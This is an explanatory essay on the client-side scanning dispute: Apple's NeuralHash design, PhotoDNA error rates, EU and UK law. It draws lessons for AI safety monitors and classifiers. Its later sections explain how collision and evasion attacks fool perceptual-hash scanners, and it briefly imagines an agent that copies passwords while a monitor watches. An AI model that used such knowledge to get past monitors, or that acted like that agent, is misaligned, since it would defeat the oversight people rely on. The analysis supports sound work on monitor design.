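# What the client-side scanning dispute teaches about trusting AI safety monitors

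## How client-side scanning works, and what it shares with AI safety monitors

Client-side scanning searches a person's own device for forbidden material. Before the phone or computer encrypts or uploads a file, software on the device compares it with targets that someone else has chosen and reports any match. Most proposals aim to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They search on the device because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A company that carries such messages cannot inspect them on its servers, but its software could inspect them on the phone, where they are readable.

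Apple announced a scanning plan in August 2021, and European and British lawmakers have since argued over whether to require, permit or forbid something similar. Landau (2021), a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, summarizes both sides in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Supporters argue that people without CSAM have nothing to fear, because the scan runs on the phone and no information leaves it unless it holds targeted material. Landau replies that a scanner on everybody's phone amounts to bulk surveillance, and that little would stop its operators from using it to search for other material.

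Developers of artificial intelligence face a related problem. An AI safety monitor watches an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal workings or actions for signs of danger. It may need information that malicious people could use to cause harm, or access to things people expected to keep private, and outsiders can seldom inspect it. The scanning dispute produced detailed designs, published attacks and several draft laws, which provide evidence about how well such arrangements work. How much of that evidence applies to AI monitors depends on how the two kinds of system work.

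### Fingerprints and classifiers

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called a hash. With a cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, changing a single pixel of a picture flips about half of the hash's 256 bits. Some different files must have the same SHA-256 hash, because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but no known method could find such a pair in a practical amount of time. A cryptographic hash is therefore excellent for showing that a file has not changed. It is nearly useless for finding copies of a picture, because saving the picture at slightly lower quality creates a new file with an unrelated hash.

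A perceptual hash, by contrast, is a short fingerprint of an image that should stay the same, or nearly the same, when somebody resizes or recompresses it. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the company's plain-language account of its plan, shows a colour photo beside a black-and-white version, and both have the same hash under NeuralHash, the function Apple developed. Cropping the photo slightly doesn't change the hash either.

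Perceptual hash functions define a match in different ways. NeuralHash matches a user's image *x* to a forbidden image *t* only when their hashes, *h(x)* and *h(t)*, are equal. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older function, requires only that the two hashes be numerically close. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction. It is the full-length analysis by fourteen computer scientists and cryptographers that Landau was summarising.

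Scanning companies use fingerprints partly because short strings are quicker to compare than pictures, and partly because possessing CSAM is a crime in many countries, so they cannot keep a set of the images to compare against. A few organisations have legal protection for holding them, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. They act as custodians, which are bodies that others trust to hold illegal or dangerous material, or the list made from it, on their behalf. They give the company a hash list, the set of fingerprints that its scanner will look for.

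The tolerance that makes perceptual hashes useful also makes them less exact than people sometimes assume. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which now governs voluntary scanning in the EU, describes a hash as a "unique, non-reconvertible digital signature". Both adjectives are fair for cryptographic hashes but too strong for perceptual ones. Visibly different images sometimes share a perceptual hash, which Abelson and colleagues consider unavoidable in any function that gives similar images similar hashes. They also cite the security researcher Neal Krawetz, who showed that a PhotoDNA hash can yield a grey thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels, enough in some cases to identify a person. NeuralHash outputs are shorter and appear to reveal much less.

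A trained classifier does not need a list of known content. Its developer trains a machine-learning model on many examples of forbidden and harmless content until it sorts them correctly, and the model can then score content that nobody has catalogued. A perceptual hash can find only near copies of known images, but a classifier can flag an entirely new image of the kind it was built to detect. Classifiers are also the usual choice for text and video. Their drawback is that a mistake leaves only a score to examine, whereas someone with the right permission could trace a false hash match to a specific list entry.

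In a security review of its own plan, Apple (2021) stressed that NeuralHash does hash matching rather than classification. NeuralHash runs on a neural network, but the network's task is to determine whether two images are the same picture, and Apple did not train it on CSAM. The distinction is real but matters less for security than one might expect, because both methods take in a readable image and output a verdict. Abelson and colleagues point out that both methods need unencrypted content, produce some false positives, and depend on a collection of forbidden material that a third party may control.

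### From the server to the phone

Most technology companies that scan customers' data do it on their own servers, where the data is already stored and computing power is plentiful. Abelson and colleagues break this server-side process into six steps, then do the same for a generic client-side system.

| Step | Server-side scanning | Client-side scanning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider chooses a hashing algorithm and gives it to the custodian | The same |
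| 2 | The custodian returns a list of hashes of the targeted material | The same |
| 3 | Users send content to or through the server | The provider builds the hash list into its software and installs it on users' devices through ordinary updates |
| 4 | The server scans all uploaded content; suspect items may go to human reviewers | The software scans on the device; suspect items are likely to get a second automated scan on the server and then perhaps human review |
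| 5 | Depending on the material and local law, the provider may report confirmed matches to the police | The same |
| 6 | The custodian updates the list from time to time | The custodian updates the list, and the provider pushes it to devices |

The sequence barely changes when a classifier replaces the hash list. The provider picks a model design and a training method in step 1, the custodian trains the model on its forbidden material in step 2, and the scan in step 4 uses the model.

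A provider that scans on its own servers can keep its methods secret, but scanning on the phone means sending out the hash list or model. At least part of the scanning algorithm then has to run on hardware that belongs to users, and any of them, including the people the system is meant to catch, can take it apart and experiment on it.

Scanning on the phone also changes what can be examined. A server can examine only what a user sends to it, while software on the phone could examine anything stored there, including notes the owner never meant to send or back up. Only the designer's decisions keep it from doing so. The provider, meanwhile, loses the ability to compare millions of accounts at once, which is how spam filters improve daily from user reports. A scanner on a phone has only one person's files and a limited processor.

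The alert doesn't have to go to the police either. In some variants, the software only warns the user, or tells the parent of a child who owns the device. Abelson and colleagues distinguish clients from servers by whether the space is private or public, regardless of the underlying technology. They count a personal file server at home as a client, and a public blog as a server even if its author hosts it personally.

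### One photo in Apple's design

Apple never switched its system on, but it published enough detail to show how the system would handle a single photo. Suppose an iPhone user in the United States takes a picture of a beach. If the user has turned off iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, the software does nothing, because it computes hashes only for photos that are about to be uploaded there.

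Apple would have built an encrypted list of hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions and shipped it inside the operating system. It would also have published a root hash (a fingerprint of the whole list) for outsiders to check. If iCloud Photos was on, the phone would have computed each photo's NeuralHash just before upload and compared it with the encrypted list using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique for finding which items two collections have in common without exposing the rest of either. The user could not have read the list, and nothing on the phone would have revealed whether a photo matched.

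The phone then puts the hidden result in a safety voucher, an encrypted packet that also contains the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone sends the voucher to Apple's servers with the photo. The voucher has two layers of encryption, and Apple can remove the outer one only if the photo matched an entry on the list, so it can't read the voucher for the beach photo.

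If the picture is a known abuse image, the outer layer opens but the inner one stays locked, because the inner layer's key depends on the match threshold, the number of matches an account must reach before anyone may look at it. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30, which it chose to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. Threshold secret sharing enforces this limit by splitting a secret, here a decryption key, into pieces called shares that are useless until there are enough of them. Apple gives the example of a secret split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares reconstruct the secret but nine reveal nothing about it.

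In the classic secret-sharing scheme, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree *t* − 1, where *t* is the threshold, and each share is one point on the polynomial. For *t* = 2 the polynomial is a straight line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. The same holds for larger *t* when there are fewer than *t* points. Each matching photo in Apple's design contributes one share of a key, and below the threshold every possible key remains as likely as before. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) singles out the combination of secret sharing and private set intersection as the interesting part of the construction. The combination reveals the overlap between two sets only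 once the overlap is large enough.

Somebody at Apple might still try to count an account's matches by counting how many outer layers open. To prevent this, the phone occasionally replaces a real voucher with a synthetic one that contains only noise. Below the threshold, the servers cannot tell synthetic vouchers from real matches, so they cannot produce a true count for any account.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would be able to open the vouchers for the matching photos and no others. A second, independent perceptual hash would check the low-resolution copies, to guard against innocent images doctored to match. Employees would then review the remaining matches. Apple does not hold the original abuse images, so reviewers could not compare a flagged photo with the one it matched. They would judge whether the low-resolution copies showed CSAM. If so, they would disable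 the account and send a report to NCMEC, which works with the police. Users who thought this was a mistake could appeal.

The design is ingenious. For a given list and threshold, the cryptography strictly limits what Apple can see of an account. But the cryptography doesn't control what goes into the list or who may lower the threshold later. For those, Apple relied on procedural safeguards: its rules for compiling the list, its human reviewers, and a promise to refuse requests to add anything other than CSAM. Much of the dispute has been about whether these safeguards were enough.

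### From Apple's plan to the talks of 2026

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced the photo scanner together with two other child-safety features, which affected different people and different products, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) notes. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and published attacks on it. Apple then postponed the launch and never revived the plan. *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* records the postponement on 4 September. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, links to an earlier post headed "Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning" and dated 7 December 2022.

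By then the argument had moved to legislatures. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a messaging service needs an exemption to look for CSAM, and a temporary 2021 regulation gave one to companies that scan voluntarily. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed permanent rules, which critics came to call "Chat Control". They would have let authorities order a service to detect CSAM, including images that no custodian had yet catalogued. The proposal did not require a particular technique, and it described end-to-end encryption favorably. Abelson and colleagues argue that a provider could comply only by scanning on the device or by abandoning that encryption, so the proposal would in effect require client-side scanning.

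In Britain, the draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 covered CSAM and also some legal speech that some people might find upsetting. Parliament passed a revised version as the Online Safety Act in 2023. The Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in both private messages and public posts. In September 2023, Stephen Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, said Ofcom could require this only where it was technically feasible.

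The EU's member states took three and a half years to agree on their answer to the Commission. According to *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025), while Denmark held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, it tried to revive mandatory detection orders, even for encrypted services. It gave up in autumn 2025 after strong opposition from several governments. The Council's position, adopted on 26 November 2025, leaves out such orders and would make voluntary scanning permanent. Negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission began that December.

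While they went on, the temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament had voted down an extension. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that it returned on 23 July, when the Council accepted a replacement that runs until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that the replacement excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, so it still doesn't cover WhatsApp and Signal. The Council added that accepting the temporary text did not commit it to a position on the permanent one.

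At the start of December 2026, negotiators had not yet agreed on the permanent text, and they had set themselves a deadline of 8 December. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, describes encrypted content as provisionally out of scope. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual abuse). Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific users and known material, with prior approval. A leak then suggested that encrypted content might not stay excluded. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the Irish presidency had proposed to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme, which the German Bar Association thinks could allow client-side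 scanning. More than five years after Apple's announcement, the debate in Brussels has shifted from whether a government may order a company to scan everyone's encrypted messages on the device to whether a company may choose to scan them.

### Three kinds of AI safety monitor

The AI safety monitors that most people have encountered, usually without noticing, are classifiers on chat services. A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text or other content into dangerous and harmless, and a company that offers a chatbot can run one on what users type and what the chatbot writes back. When the classifier's score passes some limit, the service can withhold the answer or refer the conversation to an employee. This is server-side scanning with a trained model. The text is already readable on the company's machines, because the chatbot could not otherwise respond to it.

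Other monitors watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. The monitor, often a second AI model, reads the record of those actions and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. It can halt the work or alert a person if, say, an agent told to tidy a database starts copying passwords out of it. Because the monitor is checking a machine rather than a person, some of the objections to searching people's phones don't apply. Others still do, because the record includes whatever the agent handled, which may be a firm's source code or a customer's letters.

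The AI safety checks most like Apple's scanner are built into hardware or software held by the customers they are supposed to constrain. A developer that lets people download a model can package a safety classifier with it, and some proposed AI chips would report their location or refuse certain uses.

Another feature in Apple's 2021 announcement is the mildest form of this design. A classifier in the Messages app on children's accounts warned a child who was about to view or send a sexually explicit image. It ran entirely on the phone and reported nothing to Apple. Parents who had opted in were notified if a child under 13 went ahead despite two warnings. The classifier examined people's pictures rather than an AI model's behaviour, so it only loosely resembles an AI safety monitor. But Apple later released a revised version of it and abandoned the photo scanner, which suggests that the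 public cares at least as much about who receives the alert as about where the scan runs.

One thing these monitors share with client-side scanning is a need for dangerous material. To build a classifier that stops a chatbot from giving out a chemical weapon recipe, developers have to teach it the difference between such a recipe and an ordinary chemistry lesson. That takes examples of both, or at least convincing imitations, and more examples to test whether the classifier works. Somebody therefore has to write, collect and store the kind of text the classifier is meant to block, much as NCMEC has to store the images it wants to eliminate.

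The other need is privileged access. A person planning an attack may spread the preparation over a dozen conversations, each innocent on its own. A monitor can connect them only if it can read private chats and keep some record of them. Because there is no way to tell beforehand whose chats are worth reading, it will also read those of people asking about an illness or a divorce. Monitors that need both dangerous knowledge and privileged access require the most trust, but some need mainly one. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting files needs a great deal of access and hardly any dangerous knowledge, while the reverse is true of a classifier that checks a public database of scientific papers for weapons recipes.

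The scanning dispute has produced evidence on four questions about monitors. The first concerns collisions and their equivalents in classifiers: how often does harmless content set off the monitor, whether by accident or because somebody designed it to, and how easily does dangerous content get past? The second is about mission creep, the widening of a monitor's targets, reach or uses beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. The third is who holds the dangerous material and decides what counts as a target, and what happens when these custodians make a mistake or come under pressure. The fourth is auditability, or how anyone other than the operator can check what the monitor looks for and what it has done if the list or the training data is too dangerous to publish.

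## False alarms without an attacker

A natural collision occurs when two visibly different, unaltered images happen to share a fingerprint. Apple knew that NeuralHash would produce some. Its plan depended on collisions being rare and on an innocent person's photo library almost never containing 30 of them. Both conditions can fail without anyone tampering with an image.

### Apple's accuracy test

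Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with a hash list made from NCMEC's collection. Three matched, and human review confirmed that all three were errors. In a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, none matched.

Finding no errors in 500,000 images is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual rule of thumb is that when a test of *n* items finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which here is six in a million. Adult pornography is probably the legal material most like the targets, so a much bigger sample of it would have been useful.

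A rate of three in 100 million still means errors every day on a large service. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, a critique of Apple's figures, points out that WhatsApp users were already uploading 4.5 billion photos a day in 2017. At the rate Apple measured, that would produce about 135 false matches a day, so a company that reported people over a single match would accuse innocent customers daily.

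To limit false alarms, Apple set a threshold of 30 matches before an account would be flagged. In choosing that number, it assumed one false match per million photos. That is about 33 times the rate in its tests, though Apple described the difference as two orders of magnitude. It also assumed a photo library larger than any customer actually had. If every account had the one-in-a-trillion chance of a false flag that Apple promised, the chance of even one false flag among 1.5 billion accounts would be about 1 in 670. The threshold also meant that a person with 29 known abuse images would have gone unnoticed.

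Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on a technical blog, calls this a fairly reasonable procedure as long as nobody is attacking the system. It adds that one could work backwards from the published figures to the library size Apple had in mind, but leaves the sum undone. It's a short one. Suppose each of *n* photos has the same small chance *p* of a false match, and the errors are independent of each other. The number of false matches in the library then closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *np*, and the chance of reaching the threshold is

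P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summing over k from 0 to 29.

At one error per million photos, a library of five million would produce five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion. Apple's promise holds until the library reaches nearly 5.8 million photos, so Apple probably had a library of several million in mind.

| Chance of error per photo | Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of reaching 30 |
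|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | Effectively zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 5 million | 5 | About 3 in 100 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | About 1 in 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | About 1 in 46 |

The last two rows describe a person whose photos produce false matches at a hundred times Apple's worst-case rate. With 100,000 photos, that person's risk of being wrongly flagged is 250,000 times what Apple promised. With 200,000, the risk is no longer negligible. A threshold greatly reduces the risk when the expected number of false matches is well below it, but does little once that number gets close.

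### Errors that come in clusters

Apple's calculation assumes that every photo has the same chance of a false match, and that one false match makes another no more likely. Neither assumption holds for real photo libraries, because different people photograph different things, and each person tends to photograph the same things repeatedly.

Open Privacy objected that Apple had not said what kinds of images were in its 100 million test photos, and that a general-purpose hash might not treat all kinds alike. An early outside test gave this objection some support. For Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), the software developer Brad Dwyer searched ImageNet, a public collection of 1.43 million images. He found 595 matches, excluding exact duplicates. Most were correct matches between versions of the same picture, such as copies with different sizes or watermarks. Two were real collisions,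 in which an image of a nail matched one of a ski and an image of a hatchet matched one of a nematode worm.

Dwyer concluded that NeuralHash worked better than he had expected and that Apple's measured rate was plausible. He also noticed that the colliding pictures had solid-coloured backgrounds. Two pairs are limited evidence, but an online seller who has photographed thousands of products against a white sheet might well have a far higher error rate than the average customer, and a promise about "any given account" has to cover that seller too.

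The false match rate also depends on the length of the hash list, which Apple did not publish, because every extra entry gives an innocent photo another chance to match. ImageNet contains about a trillion distinct pairs of images, so Dwyer's result amounts to two collisions per trillion comparisons. At that rate, a list of 15,000 hashes would give roughly the error rate that Apple measured, while a list of a million would give two false matches per million photos, double Apple's assumed worst case.

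Bursts of near-identical photos can also cause false alarms. The shots in a burst tend to share a fingerprint, so if one falsely matches, the others probably will too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a library of 30,000 photos consists of 1,000 bursts of 30 shots each, and the system counts every shot separately. One falsely matching burst is then enough to reach the threshold. At one error per million, the chance of this is about one in a thousand, a billion times what Apple promised. Counting repeated matches to the same list entry only once would fix the burst problem, but it wouldn't help the seller.

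Apple's second hash would probably have rejected the seller's product photos, and if it hadn't, an employee would have looked at 30 low-resolution pictures of teapots and closed the case without reporting the seller to the police. The independence assumption matters most for systems that lack those later checks, or whose reviewers can't so easily tell that an alarm is false.

### Natural collisions among faces

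The most thorough independent test of both functions came five years after Apple's announcement. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) ran NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on 202,599 celebrity portraits from the public CelebA dataset and on the same number of photographs without people. They chose faces because faces are common in both abuse images and the photos on ordinary phones. They also repeated the NeuralHash test with the portraits blurred to various degrees, since abusers sometimes blur faces to avoid identification.

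Neither function produced a single false collision among the photographs without people. Among the unblurred faces, NeuralHash produced 12, and the first appeared after about 2^16 images, or some 70,000. An ideal 96-bit hash would reach its first collision only after about 2^48 images, which is 280 trillion. (The exponent is half of 96 because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images.)

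The gap arises because NeuralHash doesn't spread faces evenly over its possible outputs. In an ideal hash, each bit is 1 about half the time, independently of the others. The photographs without people came close to this. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and for heavily blurred faces 61 were. Many bits were also correlated with one another. The uneven bits alone would have put the first collision among unblurred faces at around 2^43.5 images, so the correlations must account for most of the shortfall.

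Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express the result as an effective hash length, the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often. If *q* of *N* images share a hash with a visibly different image, the effective length is approximately log2(*N*²/*q*). For the unblurred portraits, *q* was 24, and NeuralHash's 96-bit hash collided about as often as an ideal 31-bit hash would.

PhotoDNA's hashes have 1,152 bits. Microsoft has not published how close two hashes must be to match, so the researchers tried distance limits of 150 and 175, the ends of a range that earlier work had recommended. They also measured how often each function missed copies, using at least 4,629 images in the dataset that they judged to be duplicates or near-duplicates of others.

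| Function and images | False collisions | Effective length | Copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | 30.7 bits | 64.7% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 270 | 26.0 bits | 47.3% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, limit 150 | 1 | 34.2 bits | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, unblurred faces, limit 175 | 32 | 29.2 bits | 17.8% |

The earlier work had found no false positives in that range and fewer than 1% of copies missed. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results and was looking into solutions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. A newer version has been on Macs since around the end of 2023, without explanation from Apple, and it produced even more collisions on blurred faces.

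The collision counts are solid, but the large-scale estimates that the researchers draw from them are easy to misread. They project that among 100 million unblurred portraits, NeuralHash would have a false positive rate of 5.46%, and PhotoDNA at the looser limit 16.1%. These percentages count images that share a hash with any other image in the same set, so they rise as the set grows. A scanner compares each user's photo with the list, not with other users' photos, so a billion more innocent photos on other people's phones leave the risk to any one photo unchanged. The 5.46% would be a scanner's real error rate only if its list held about 100 million hashes of similar portraits.

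The rate per pair generalizes better. Twelve collisions among about 20.5 billion pairs is one in 1.7 billion. If a list contained a million portraits of this kind, a new portrait would have roughly a 1 in 1,700 chance of falsely matching one of them, almost 600 times the rate Apple assumed. Somebody with 20,000 such portraits could expect about 12 false matches.

That is very hard to reconcile with Apple's three errors in 100 million unless the real photos and the real list were much more varied than CelebA, which they probably were. CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera, and more than 70% of them are white. The researchers acknowledge that it may not represent abuse images, which they had no access to. Apple measured the right quantity, but outsiders cannot examine its data. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured a related quantity on a dataset that anyone can download. Their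 study doesn't refute Apple's average, but it does show that error rates differ greatly between kinds of photo, and photos of faces are common.

The 64.7% miss rate needs similar caution, because the researchers' examples of images that should match include two shots of a person in nearly the same pose. Apple might reasonably say that the second shot is a different picture, so some of the misses may not be failures. But if the rate did hold for real abuse images, a collector would need to have about 85 images from the list, on average, before 30 of them matched.

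### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

In a 2023 report on voluntary scanning, the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to testimony that Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, submitted to the US Congress in 2019. Farid did not explain in the testimony how the number was obtained.

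The same number appeared earlier as a target. When Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up requirements for the technology in 2008, one was that it should wrongly classify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion times. People may have gradually come to cite this design goal as a finding, which seems at least as likely as somebody later testing PhotoDNA and finding that it met the requirement exactly. By the rule of thumb above, confirming such a rate would require testing about 150 billion harmless images without a single error.

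It is also unclear whether the 50 billion refers to pairs of images or to individual images. At the stricter limit, the 2026 study found one false match among about 20 billion pairs of portraits. One collision is too few for a precise estimate, but the result is surprisingly close to the official claim if that claim refers to pairs. The 2008 requirement refers to images, however, and each image is compared with the whole list. If the list has a million entries, one false match in 20 billion pairs becomes one in 20,000 images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe PhotoDNA as many orders of magnitude worse than claimed, but much of that gap could come from the difference between counting pairs and counting images.

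Companies calculate error rates in still other ways. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% for the EU in 2024, which the researchers consider consistent with their own estimates. But Meta divided the roughly 1,800 items it restored after appeals by the 1.5 million it had acted on. The result depends on how many people appealed and doesn't account for how many harmless pictures the scanner checked. Google reported that its human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items its hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, uses classifiers to look for new abuse images and grooming. Its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases the software flagged as grooming.

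These numbers can't be ranked against each other or against Apple's. They suggest that a hash matcher's flags are usually right, and that classifiers looking for new material are wrong more often. At the same underlying accuracy, the share of flags that are correct can be high or low depending on how common the forbidden material is, which matters for AI monitors.

### What reaches the police

An alarm can pass every technical check and still not be relevant under criminal law. Most large American platforms send their reports to NCMEC, which forwards those about foreign users to the police in their countries. According to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint release by Germany's interior ministry (BMI), Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM), the BKA received 205,728 such reports in 2024, of which only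 106,353, about 52%, were relevant under German criminal law.

In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch says his office passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. One case can combine several reports, so police did not necessarily drop the other 90,000. Münch also says that 75% of leads allow investigators to identify a suspect, and he expects this to rise to 95% if a new law makes internet providers keep connection records for three months.

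The other 48% is good evidence that scanning sends the police a lot of material they can't use but spend time sorting. Critics of scanning cite it as proof that the technology fails, but it isn't an error rate for hash matching, because the total includes reports from classifiers and from users, as well as pictures that break a company's rules or American law but not German law. If hash matching were wrong nearly half the time, Google's reviewers would have rejected far more than 10 of 1,834 items.

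The best-known false accusation also occurred without a hash collision. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, photographed his toddler's infected genitals for a doctor. According to Gizmodo's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, Google disabled his account two days later for "harmful content" and rejected his appeal. It also reported him to NCMEC, which alerted the police. The police obtained search warrants for his data, and Mark learned of the investigation only about ten months later.

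The police found that no crime had occurred. By then, the father had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and family photos, as well as his phone plan, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. The digital-rights group EFF notes that he sent Google the police department's finding and still didn't get his account back. Police in Houston cleared a second father in similar circumstances.

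Mark's photo was new, so no hash list could have flagged it, but Google's classifier did. The classifier may have been right in a narrow sense, since the photo did show a naked child, but it couldn't determine why the photo had been taken. Human review should have caught this, but Google employees looked at the flagged photo and the rest of Mark's photo collection and didn't change their minds. Apple's plan also relied on human reviewers as its last safeguard, but their job would have been easier, because a picture flagged through a hash collision is usually obviously irrelevant.

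A correct hash match can also flag someone who has done nothing wrong. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive. He didn't know that it contained abuse images, and apparently neither did the many researchers who had cited it. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which got it taken down, but it took him months to regain access to his accounts.

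A longer hash would prevent collisions, but it would not have helped Russo or either of the two fathers. They needed someone to consider an explanation before closing the account, and an appeal that could succeed. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but Jon Callas, then a technologist at EFF, suspected that cases like Mark's were more common than the few in the news. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) puts Google's totals for 2021 at more than 600,000 reports and more than 270,000 disabled accounts. If 0.5% of those accounts were disabled by mistake, a rate near Google's own for hash matching, about 1,350 people would have been affected that year.

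### The same arithmetic for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers are more like the system that flagged Mark than like NeuralHash. They have to judge new text, and their error rates are much higher than the one Apple assumed. But they have improved quickly. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block requests for help with weapons such as nerve agents. The version introduced in early 2025 raised the share of real traffic that Claude models refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 the company reported a refusal rate of about 0.05% for a newer version. That rate includes any justified refusals, so the share of harmless traffic it blocks can't be much higher.

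One wrong refusal in 2,000 messages is a good result for a chatbot, but it is 500 times the error rate Apple assumed for a single photo. The consequences of such an error rate depend on how rare the real targets are.

Suppose a service handles a billion messages, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It raises 900 true alarms and about 500,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 560 is real. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, one reviewer would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them all, and would spend nearly all of that time reading innocent people's conversations.

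The imbalance comes almost entirely from the rarity of dangerous messages. Catching all 1,000 instead of 900 would barely change it. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 1.1 million, which is close to the rate Apple assumed for NeuralHash. If dangerous messages were a hundred times as common, about 15% of the same classifier's alarms would be real. Nobody knows how many dangerous messages any large chat service carries, because the ones a classifier misses are never recorded as dangerous. A published false-flag rate therefore isn't enough to work out what share of a monitor's alarms are real.

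A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads everything the first one flagged, confirming 99% of the truly dangerous messages and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 891 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. Apple planned its second hash for a similar purpose. But this calculation again assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Two language models trained on similar data may well misread the same pharmacology question in the same way, and the second check would then remove far less than 99% of the false alarms.

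Borrowing Apple's match threshold would be harder. It suited scanning for abuse images because many collectors have a lot of them, so Apple could ignore the first 29 matches and still find the worst offenders. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent may need only one good answer. A monitor that waited for 30 alarms would miss that person, though it might catch someone who spread the work over many requests.

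A threshold of 30 alarms would also catch the wrong people. With a false-flag rate of 0.05%, an average user who sends 2,000 messages a year can expect one false alarm and will practically never reach 30. A virologist's ordinary questions look much more like the messages the classifier is meant to catch. If 2% of them set it off, 1,500 messages would produce 30 expected alarms and a slightly better than even chance of reaching the threshold. The virologist is in the same position as the seller with the white sheet, but is harder to clear, because a reviewer can recognise a teapot at a glance and may need another virologist to judge whether a question about viral proteins is innocent.

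How high an error rate is acceptable in a monitor depends on what follows an alarm. If a chatbot wrongly withholds an answer, the user is annoyed, rewords the question and usually moves on. Mark's alarm led to the closure of his account and a police investigation. An error rate of 0.05% is tolerable for withholding answers, but scanning a billion messages at that rate would send police half a million reports about harmless ones, more than twice the number the BKA received from NCMEC in 2024.

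## Collision attacks: deliberate false alarms and evasion

Error rates on ordinary photos apply only when nobody is trying to fool the scanner. An attacker can use software to alter an image until its fingerprint matches another image's, or until it no longer matches anything on the list.

In cryptography, a collision is any two different inputs with the same hash, and a second preimage is an input made to match the hash of an existing one. For an ideal 96-bit hash, finding a second preimage by blind search would take about 2^96 attempts, compared with about 2^48 for a collision. A match between two of an attacker's own pictures endangers nobody, but if a harmless-looking picture matches an entry on the hash list, the scanner will flag it on anybody's phone. Papers about scanning often use "collision" for both kinds of match, and "collision attack" usually means making a second preimage of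 a listed image. The attacker needs that image's hash, but not the image itself.

A collision attack can frame an innocent person who receives and keeps the picture. It can also flood reviewers with false matches, which delays their work on real ones. Evasion means altering a forbidden image so that it looks the same to people but no longer matches the list. This harms the children in the images, because the person sharing them goes unnoticed.

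Making forged matches harder tends to make evasion easier, and vice versa. Nobody knows how to forge a match under SHA-256, but the smallest change to a file evades it. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* explains that perceptual hashes make evasion harder but forgery easier. That tradeoff is reasonable on a company's server, where outsiders can't examine the algorithm. Once attackers have the algorithm, both attacks become fairly easy.

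### A collision within hours

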